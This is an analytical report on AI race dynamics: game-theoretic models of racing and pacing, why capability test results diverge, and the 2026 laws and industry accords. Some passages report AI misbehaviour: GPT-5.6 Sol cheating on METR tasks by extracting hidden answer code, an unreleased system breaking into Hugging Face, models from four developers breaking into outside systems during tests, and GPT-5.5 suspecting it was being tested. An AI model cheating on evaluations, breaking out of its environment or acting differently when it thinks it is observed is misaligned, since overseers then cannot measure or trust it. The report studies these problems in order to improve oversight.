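In all the calculations so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. But losing developers can have accidents too, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are more dangerous when the loser's safety also matters. If both sides' safety matters equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, the safety that each side chooses falls by up to 45 percent. Safety falls because each side bears all the disadvantages of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

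### When the developer behind gambles

A developer that learns it is behind may not give up. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. Each can always see how much the other knows. In every period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker but relatively safe version, or use the most powerful version it can build.

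In a simplified version, the trailing state will certainly lose if it waits. If it uses the technology now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues count a victory as 0, a disaster as −1 and a defeat as −e, where e is the level of enmity. Using the technology now is then better than waiting if 0.4e is greater than 0.1, so enmity must be above 0.25. If the chance of winning is only 5 percent, enmity must be above about 0.67.

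The full model gives a similar result. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back until it catches up, and the race becomes more dangerous when it does. A hostile and fairly capable laggard gambles while it is behind, and the race becomes safer if it catches up, because it can then compete using technology it understands better. So knowing that a rival is six months behind is not enough to reassure a developer, which would also need to know how badly the rival wants to win and what it could do with the model it already has.

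Progress on safety can also increase the overall risk. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the most powerful version has a 22 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. The states can then settle into an equilibrium in which each waits to use that version until it has fully mastered the technology. If engineers reduce the chance to 16 percent, the only equilibrium is for both states to use the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster.

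Risk compensation matters less when enmity is high, because hostile states are more likely to use their most powerful technology anyway. Large safety improvements also help once the technology is safe enough. But if a developer gives a rival a half-finished safeguard, the rival might release a model it would otherwise have withheld. *Safety Not Guaranteed* does not show that telling a rival about one's own safeguards has this effect, because doing so would not make the rival's model any safer.

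### When two firms would slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents safety research or society's readiness for AI, rises at a steady rate g between 0 and 1.

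There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard λ is the rate at which this disaster occurs, so a λ of 0.05 per year means a risk of about 5 percent a year. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

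Suppose both firms are at the threshold, and that λ is the same however far above it they go. If both pace themselves, moving at speed g forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they are never in danger. Each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any time, and each firm is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times its current annual profit.

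With r = 0.15, α = 0.20, β = 0.10 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 10 years' profit and racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ) years' profit, so pacing is worth more when λ is above 0.05. In general, the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that both firms give up by pacing.

Even above this cutoff, a firm may gain by racing, because it does not control its rival's choice. If the rival keeps pacing whatever happens, the firm that races pulls ahead and is worth 1/(r − α + gβ + λ), which is 1/λ with these numbers.

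| λ | Both pace | Both race | One races while the other keeps pacing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | 50 for the racer | Racing |
| 0.07 | 10 | 8.3 | 14.3 for the racer | Racing and pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | 8.3 for the racer | Pacing |

At a λ of 0.07, a firm that expects its rival to keep pacing would rather race, because it gets 14.3 from racing and 10 from pacing. It paces only if it expects the rival to respond to its racing. One arrangement that works is for both firms to pace until one of them races, and then for both to race forever. The firm that races first then gets 8.3 if its rival notices at once, which is less than the 10 it would get from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a gentler arrangement, in which a firm that falls behind races until it catches up and the leader decides when to wait for it.

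Racing is also an equilibrium in the middle row. The danger depends on the more capable firm, so a firm that slows down alone loses ground and is still exposed to its rival's technology. Both firms would still prefer pacing, so they are in much the same position as the players in the assurance game.

Racing stops being an equilibrium when λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.10 here. A firm at the threshold then gains by pacing for a while, even if its rival keeps racing and narrows the gap. The bottom row shows that pacing no longer requires a threat either, since 8.3 is less than 10.

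Faster progress on safety helps in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the other from 0.10 to 0.04, because pacing firms can move nearly as fast as racing ones. Stafford and colleagues reach a less encouraging result, partly because they consider improvements to one dangerous version of a technology, and these can make that version tempting to use.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm counts only its own lost profits from a disaster. A firm that also cared about the public would be more willing to pace. Fudenberg and Koh also make the stronger assumption that both firms know the hazard and agree on where the safety threshold is, but real developers disagree about both.

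### Hidden models and slow detection

A developer often has a better model than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a lag L between building a capability and deploying it, and assumed that a rival learns about the capability only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races throughout the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react.

At a λ of 0.07, a developer that races in secret gets a payoff of 8.3 if its rival responds at once and 14.3 if its rival never responds. The longer the rival takes to respond, the higher the payoff. Pacing collapses when the payoff exceeds 10, which happens if the rival takes more than about 4.7 years to respond.

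| λ | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.052 | About 5 months |
| 0.06 | About 2.1 years |
| 0.07 | About 4.7 years |
| 0.12 | Pacing survives any lag |

These figures use invented growth rates, so the number of years doesn't apply to real companies. But secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the danger is greater, firms can tolerate longer lags because they have more to lose from racing.

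Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who can follow their internal work. A shorter lag makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is still an equilibrium whatever the lag.

The model also leaves out the danger from hidden AI systems, because it assumes that an internal system brings in no profit and creates no risk until the firm deploys it. An unreleased OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so this assumption clearly understates the risk. Firms might be less tempted to start a secret race if they knew it could destroy them before anyone found out, but the public would also be in danger sooner.

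Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model concerns firms that can stop but never restart. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

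Even perfect information does not remove the pressure to compete. In one of the paper's examples, two firms each see at once when the other stops, and the hazard grows as the technology advances. If they always split the market equally, they stop after about 1.0 units of progress. If a better model wins customers from the rival, they stop somewhere between about 1.9 and 3.5 units, which means they take much more risk.

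If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground while the other carries on, and the danger continues. When detection is slower than a certain threshold, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With fast enough detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm prefers to stop second, so they may go further than they would with perfect information.

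Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If this suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. If it is weak, the chance that two sensible firms race forever becomes very small.

At moderate levels of trust, slightly faster monitoring can make matters worse. A firm that would have stopped at once now prefers to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, because it now loses little by waiting. If both firms reason this way, neither stops early. Even faster monitoring restores the early stop, because a firm that stops can then expect its rival to notice and follow.

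### Capability, safeguards and rules

A developer can learn how capable a rival's model is, how well the rival has protected it, or what the rival will do in a given situation. Models of AI races treat these three kinds of information very differently.

| Model | Rival's capability | Rival's safeguards | Rival's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Hidden in two cases, known in one | Never seen, but correctly inferred as far as capability is known | Known |
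| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Hidden in two cases, known in one | Never seen, but correctly inferred as far as capability is known | Known |
| Stafford and colleagues | Always known | Correctly predicted | Known |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Known at once or after a lag | One safety threshold for both firms | Known |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | A firm may learn late that its rival has stopped | Not included | A firm may doubt that its rival will ever stop |

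The models thoroughly cover only information about capability. News about a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are, how hostile they are and how much a small lead matters. Proof that a rival is close behind is the most likely to do harm. But when both sides want to keep pace with each other, prompt news about capability lets each check that the other has not pulled ahead.

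None of the models compares a race in which developers can see each other's safeguards with one in which they can't. A developer that learns its rival is being careful might feel reassured, or it might be tempted to overtake while the rival is moving slowly. Learning that a rival is careless can spread carelessness. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to copy an opponent who had just cut corners.

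Knowing a rival's rule for responding seems most useful in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. A firm has a reason to keep pacing if it knows its rival will answer racing with racing, but not if it expects no response. But a firm following such a rule also responds to mistakes, as in tit for tat.

None of the models includes two developers with different testing regimes. All developers measure capability on the same scale, and any information they have about capability is accurate. The 2013 formula still gives a rough idea of what a bad test could do. In the first example, A leads B by 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If A relies on a test that overstates B's capability by 0.1, A thinks its lead is only 0.1 and cuts its safety to 0.2. A still wins, but the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent.

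Now suppose B's testers do too little elicitation, so their published results understate its ability by 0.2. A thinks its lead is 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.8. If B realises this, it can win with a safety level just under 0.6, which makes the risk of disaster slightly above 40 percent. A loses a race it should have won, but the public is safer than if A had known B's true ability. A shared test that corrected both errors would therefore increase the risk in this case and reduce it in the other.

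Different safety doctrines are easier to model. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster, and found that a cautious state takes more risks against a careless rival than against another cautious one, even though it understands its rival correctly.

The same problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's example if the firms disagree about the danger. Suppose A believes λ is 0.02 and B believes it is 0.07. B publishes a rule that it will pace as long as A does and race if A races. A reads the rule, believes it and races anyway, because by its own estimate a race between them is worth 14.3 years' profit and pacing is worth 10.

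## Why test results do not compare, and what shared tests would change

Developers would have less to disagree about if they agreed on what each model can do. At present, two teams can test the same model for the same ability and publish very different scores without either making a mistake. A rival that sees only one score may badly misjudge the model.

### Ten tries at the same lock

Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts to break into a certain kind of computer. Developers A and B both require stronger safeguards once a model scores 50 percent. A gives the model one attempt at each computer, so it scores 30 percent, which is below the threshold. B allows ten independent attempts at each computer and counts a success if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, so the model scores 97 percent and B has to strengthen its safeguards. Even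 two attempts would have been enough, since 1 − 0.7^2 is 51 percent.

The same ten attempts can produce other scores too:

| What the tester counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt | 30% |
| Computers with at least one success in ten | 97% |
| Computers with more successes than failures | 5% |

Evaluators call the middle method pass@10. It is a good measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed and can see at once when an attempt has worked. If the first failure sets off an alarm, the average is a better guide. Someone who asks a model for ten poison recipes falls between these cases, because one recipe may work but he may not know which.

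The 97 percent figure also depends on every computer being equally hard to break into. If the model always broke into the same 30 percent of computers and never into the rest, extra attempts would leave the success rate at 30 percent.

Real results fall between these extremes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. In the cybersecurity tests, each of two openly available models had ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 easier tasks. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks in some attempts but not in others, so its score on that set would have been 57 percentage points lower if testers had required success in every attempt rather than in at least one. For the other model, the gap would have been 49 points.

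### Tools, budgets and versions

To break into a computer system, a model needs a harness, which is software that lets it run commands and remember what it has done. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when its harness condensed the earlier steps so that the model kept track of the important ones. A tester with a simpler harness would have thought the model less capable.

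Scores also depend on the test's limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The playbook cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so a score from such a test is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

More effort does not always help, however. Seah and colleagues varied the prompts, removed individual tools and doubled the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. None of these changes had much effect. On the harder puzzles, one model ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failures, but a larger budget hardly improved its score. Results depended far more on which set of puzzles a model faced than on any setting the testers changed. A stronger model may be able to use extra tokens that would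 not help a weaker one, so a budget that was generous for last year's models could be too small for this year's.

Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A model that refuses to write an attack will fail a hacking test even if it could write one. Some outside tests therefore lower the safeguards, and OpenAI (2026) points out that the results of these tests measure underlying capability, not how the public version ordinarily behaves. A rival that overlooks this could mistake a capable but well-protected model for a dangerous product.

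Two testers may not be running the same version of a model. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network of government institutes behind the joint tests, warns that companies hosting a model may run a compressed copy or limit how much text it can handle. It advises testers to compare early results with published scores and investigate any large difference.

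Weak tests delay a developer in noticing that its model has become dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by assuming that tests can miss an ability but never find one that isn't there. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−kd), where d is how far past the threshold it is. Suppose developers A and B each have a model half a unit past the threshold, and A's tests have a sensitivity of 2 while B's have a sensitivity of 4. A has a 63 percent chance of noticing, and B has an 86 percent chance. Two developers with equally dangerous models and identical rules can therefore act at different times, and the one that acts later may look reckless to the other.

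### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR published three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

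| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

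METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A rival that saw only the highest might conclude that OpenAI had moved far ahead of everyone. METR thought Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it relied on long-term trends and on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

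A rival can also draw the wrong conclusion by comparing results that were scored differently. OpenAI's playbook says that METR's time-horizon estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from cheating. A rival that compared the uncorrected figure for GPT-5.4 with the corrected one for Sol would think that OpenAI's models had got slightly worse, when the corrected figures suggest that the time horizon nearly doubled.

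The right way to treat cheating depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants working software has no use for a program that passes the test without working. Someone worried about hacking might count the same attempt as a success, since the model exploited a weakness in the test environment.

### When the graders disagree

Grading is harder when a task has no single right answer. In the other part of the government exercise, two models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. The tasks, 156 in each of nine languages, were designed to elicit fraud or leaks of private information. Human annotators and two other models then judged whether the agents had behaved safely.

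The first judge model disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the second in 23 to 41 percent. The judge models were usually more lenient than the humans. In some tasks, for example, an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed the agent for starting, but some judge models passed it because it hadn't finished. The tested models had average pass rates of 46 and 23 percent, so changing the grader could plausibly alter a score as much as changing the model.

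Human graders disagree with each other too. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health questions often disagreed about which were safe. They disagreed most about the most dangerous cases, such as those involving suicidal users. When the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the answers were again almost evenly split.

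According to interviews, the disagreements came from the psychiatrists' training. Some put immediate safety first, some tried to keep the patient engaged, and some gave more weight to culture. Averaging their scores doesn't resolve these disagreements. If one psychiatrist gives a response 5 out of 5 and another gives it 1, the average is a mediocre 3, but neither of them thinks the response is mediocre.

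Hacking is easier to judge than comforting a suicidal person, because the attacker either gets into the computer or doesn't. Disagreements like those among the psychiatrists probably affect tests of manipulation or a model's general conduct much more than tests of hacking.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Most of the tests concerned what a model tends to do, such as flatter its user or help with a crime. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards so the tests could run.

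Each company published results that favoured its rival. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but generally worse at resisting jailbreaks.

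Neither company claimed to have made an exact comparison, and their methods didn't allow one. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had designed to fool OpenAI's own models, so the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic used a Claude model to hold about 1,250 long conversations and another to score them, though the scoring model could rarely identify the model it was judging. Anthropic's tools didn't work with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, and Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

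Scoring also made these results hard to compare. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. Which company did better depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a false answer. In one jailbreak test, Claude caught up with o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

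The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, so direct rivals can evidently cooperate on testing. But they tested only models that were already public, and looked mostly at what those models were inclined to do. Neither company learned how capable the other's next model would be or what results would lead the other to hold it back. OpenAI concluded that more standardisation would make future rounds easier.

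### What a shared test has to fix

A shared test has to begin with a precise description of the ability it measures. For example, two testers could both check whether an AI system can break into a company network with ordinary defences and copy its customer records without human help, but "good at hacking" is too vague.

Even a good set of tasks becomes outdated quickly. Once every leading model scores close to 100 percent, the scores no longer show which model is better, and METR's tasks are already too short to measure the best models reliably. The organisers could replace some of the tasks each year and run older models on the new ones to keep the scores comparable, as METR did when it expanded its tasks in January 2026. This takes considerable work, because someone has to keep inventing harder problems and checking that they have solutions.

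Developers may also train their models on the test. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private. The American standards agency NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will initially focus on models that handle images as well as text.

Secret questions help less when a developer benefits from a low score. A company that sells a coding assistant wants it to do well on coding tests, but a high score on a test of its ability to help make weapons may delay its release. The company can keep that score low without seeing the questions, by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

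### How hard to try, and how to count

If testers use the same prompts and tools to elicit every model's abilities, some models will do badly only because the setup doesn't suit them, but if testers tailor the setup to each model, a difference in scores may reflect the testers' skill. NAAIMES holds that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that the best setup depends on what the tester wants to learn. OpenAI's playbook likewise recommends a fixed setup for ranking models and the strongest credible setup for finding out what one model can do.

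Developers who want to predict each other need results from both a standard harness and the best harness each model's developer can build. They could run every model once with each, at the same limits on money and time. OpenAI suggests its own open-source tool, Codex CLI, as one possible standard harness for coding agents. Rivals may reasonably worry that it suits OpenAI's models best, so a small set of harnesses from different companies would be fairer.

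Testers should report scores at several budgets, because testing at a single budget may miss an ability that appears just above it. They can also report the average cost of a success. Suppose a model breaks into a bank in 1 percent of its attempts, and each attempt costs $20. An attacker who can keep retrying would pay about $2,000 per success, far less than the $1 million they might expect to steal.

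A tester who keeps adjusting the prompts until the score improves may have found prompts that fit only those questions. NAAIMES therefore suggests using roughly 70 to 80 percent of the questions to tune the setup and keeping the rest for the final score.

The organisers should decide in advance how many attempts count and how to score refusals and cheating. If a model does the grading, humans should check a sample of its grades. Where experts still disagree, as the psychiatrists did, the organisers could publish each group's ratings separately. A developer could then say which group's judgement it follows, and rivals could predict its decisions better than they could from an average of all the ratings.

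### From a score to a decision

Even perfectly accurate test results don't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers word their thresholds differently, and the NAAIMES guide explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. METR decided that none of its time horizons for Sol was reliable, but it still had to judge whether the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It concluded that Sol did not, based partly on evidence from outside its own test.

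Developers could reduce the uncertainty by saying beforehand how they would treat a result. For example, OpenAI might announce that it will presume a model is Critical if it completes 10 of 40 network break-ins for less than $5,000 each. Anthropic might announce that the same score would lead to a review but no automatic restriction. The two companies would still follow different rules, but each could predict the other's response to a published score. They might be reluctant to commit to this, because a numerical threshold is hard to defend when a model scores just above it for a trivial reason.

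### What to publish

OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports describe the claim being tested, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for errors such as cheating. A useful entry might read: "Final version, safeguards off, standard harness, 100 million tokens, ten attempts per task, at least one success in 12 of 40 tasks, two successes excluded for cheating." A rival that scored 15 out of 40 could then tell whether the two scores were comparable.

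Some test details are dangerous to publish. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal for testers to explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold sensitive material, such as successful jailbreaks and test questions about biological weapons.

Sharing test scores may cause harm by showing lagging developers how far behind they are. In some models of AI races, a developer cuts its safety work when it learns that a rival is close. This objection is weak for AI systems already on sale, since rivals can test those themselves and their makers tend to advertise good results. It is much stronger for unreleased systems. For these, an assessor could tell rivals only whether the system has crossed an agreed threshold and whether suitable safeguards are in place. Rivals would still learn something, but less than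 they would from an exact score.

### Who runs the test

A developer knows its own model best but may have reasons not to test it thoroughly. Rivals have a strong motive to do so, but they may lack access, as Anthropic did in 2025, and they gain commercially from finding faults. The other possible testers are independent assessors and governments.

METR had unusually good access to Sol. OpenAI gave it the final model, the model's unedited reasoning and a version that OpenAI called "railfree". Such access matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's playbook, the research group Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose. The model still answered correctly, so its answers did not reveal that it suspected a test, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of suspicion in 52 percent of the samples.

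In return for access, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A suspicious rival would want an assessor whose report the developer can't veto.

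Government institutes have tested models together since at least 2024, when the American and British institutes examined OpenAI's o1 before its release (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). Later exercises by the wider network have served mainly to improve methods. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes one that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. For the exercise on agents, the report identifies the models only by letters, so developers can't use it to check their beliefs about a particular rival. The network also has no Chinese member.

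If everyone relied on one test, a flaw in it would mislead them all. Suppose a test has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If two developers use it on similar models, the chance that both miss the ability could be as high as 20 percent. If they use equally good tests that fail independently, that chance is only 4 percent, and if just one developer misses the ability, the other can warn it. The 2026 incidents at Irregular illustrate the problem, since the company's faulty test setup led to break-ins by models from four developers.

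Differences between testing regimes have some value. OpenAI noted that Anthropic's tests included unusual situations, such as opportunities for whistleblowing, that went beyond OpenAI's own priorities. A sensible compromise is for developers to share a small set of tests, so that results can be compared, and to keep running their own, which are more likely to catch what the shared tests miss.

### The standards available in late 2026

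Several organisations are working on parts of this, but most of their documents give advice on testing well and leave the choice of test to the evaluator.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, described its members' practices in a report on outside assessments. The report divides assessment into two stages, one for a model's capabilities and one for the measures that reduce its risks. Outsiders can help with either. Separating the stages makes it harder to confuse a weak model with a well-protected one.

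In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published a draft of a voluntary guide for comment. The guide covers how to choose a test, run it and report the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The NAAIMES guide, published in July, builds on this draft and adds advice for outside evaluators. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and inclinations, which are among the most important for judging a model that can hack. The network plans to cover agents next.

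The Appia Foundation, whose launch Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June, has a broader aim. Its specifications will set out requirements for AI systems and ways for assessors to check them. A company that builds on another's model could reuse the evidence its supplier has gathered. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents this as a way for institutions in different countries to trust each other's work. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are among the first members, but Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not on the initial list. If they stay out, the specifications will help little in comparing OpenAI with several of its closest rivals.

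Also in June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a standard for managing the risks of the most advanced models. The standard could eventually address how developers use test results to make decisions, which the testing guides mostly do not cover.

### What a shared test can't settle

Suppose all the developers adopt the same test, and it shows that A's new model can break into an ordinary company's network for about $1,000. A releases the model because it thinks defenders will benefit more than attackers. B has an equally capable model but holds it back because it will not accept even a small chance that an attack disables a hospital. Although they agree on what the models can do, they disagree about how much risk to accept. Their rules may differ too, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's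 do on hacking.

B learns from the shared test that A saw the danger and accepted it. Without the test, B might have wondered whether A's testers had missed the danger, and could have offered to share its own methods. But since A already knew of the danger, better testing won't change its mind. B would have to persuade A to accept less risk, or get it to agree to a rule that applies to both of them.

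## Common rules of conduct and how compliance is checked

Most of the existing laws for frontier developers broadly let each developer set its own safety rules, publish them and face a penalty for breaking them. A town could regulate speed in a similar way by letting drivers choose their own limits, paint them on their cars and face a fine for exceeding them. Pedestrians would know what to expect of each car, but some cars would still go at 60. A common limit of 30 miles an hour could stop people driving too fast.

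### Laws that hold developers to their own word

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they break it. The law lists topics that the framework must address, such as capability thresholds and outside assessment, but the developer decides what to promise.

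SB 53 leaves OpenAI and Anthropic with different rules on hacking, but it gives each company a reason to believe what the other has published. This may matter more for prediction than having the same rules, since a developer can predict what a rival will do if it knows the rival's rules and expects it to follow them. However, a developer may change its framework and has 30 days after a major change to publish the new version and its reasons, so a rival could rely on the old version for a month. The law also doesn't forbid clauses that make a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's framework has such a clause, so OpenAI could lower its safeguards because another company was careless and still be following its own framework.

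New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed contained a vague rule of conduct, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops the ban and mostly follows California's approach, but it requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

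The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, does more to make developers' safety standards alike. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a straightforward way to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and OpenAI's has none for manipulation, but both companies signed the Code, so they must assess both dangers for models they sell in Europe. Each signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could assess the same model for the same dangers and only one might release it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

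Australia may go further. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a government plan from November to require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these requirements. The government has not yet published a draft law or said which companies it would cover.

### The White House Accord and the Paris call

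On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release
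- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. If one company's controls hold back any model that can break into a bank's systems, and another's only record that a model can, both companies could pass their audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method.

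The companies came closer to a common rule of conduct when they agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". All four developers whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026 signed the agreement. Another such break-in would clearly violate it, whatever the company's own framework allowed.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed that each company is to hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The Accord will become more like a shared rule if all six adopt the same minimum, but if each writes its own, it will remain a commitment by each company to follow its own rules.

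Another group signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

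| Rule | Force | Same for every developer it covers | Left to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Thresholds, safeguards and acceptable risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Thresholds, safeguards and acceptable risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with a law | Four dangers to assess | Acceptable risk |
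| White House Accord | Voluntary | Four layers of oversight and a promise to prevent unintended hacking | How the controls work and how fast to develop AI |
| Paris call | Voluntary | Some outside testing, early warnings and shutdowns | Most details, until common technical standards exist |

None of these rules names a level of ability at which every developer must hold a model back.

### A standards authority run by the industry

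In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new American organisation to test leading AI models before their developers release them. He expected the industry to provide most of the funding, because the organisation would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google. They were modelling it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers.

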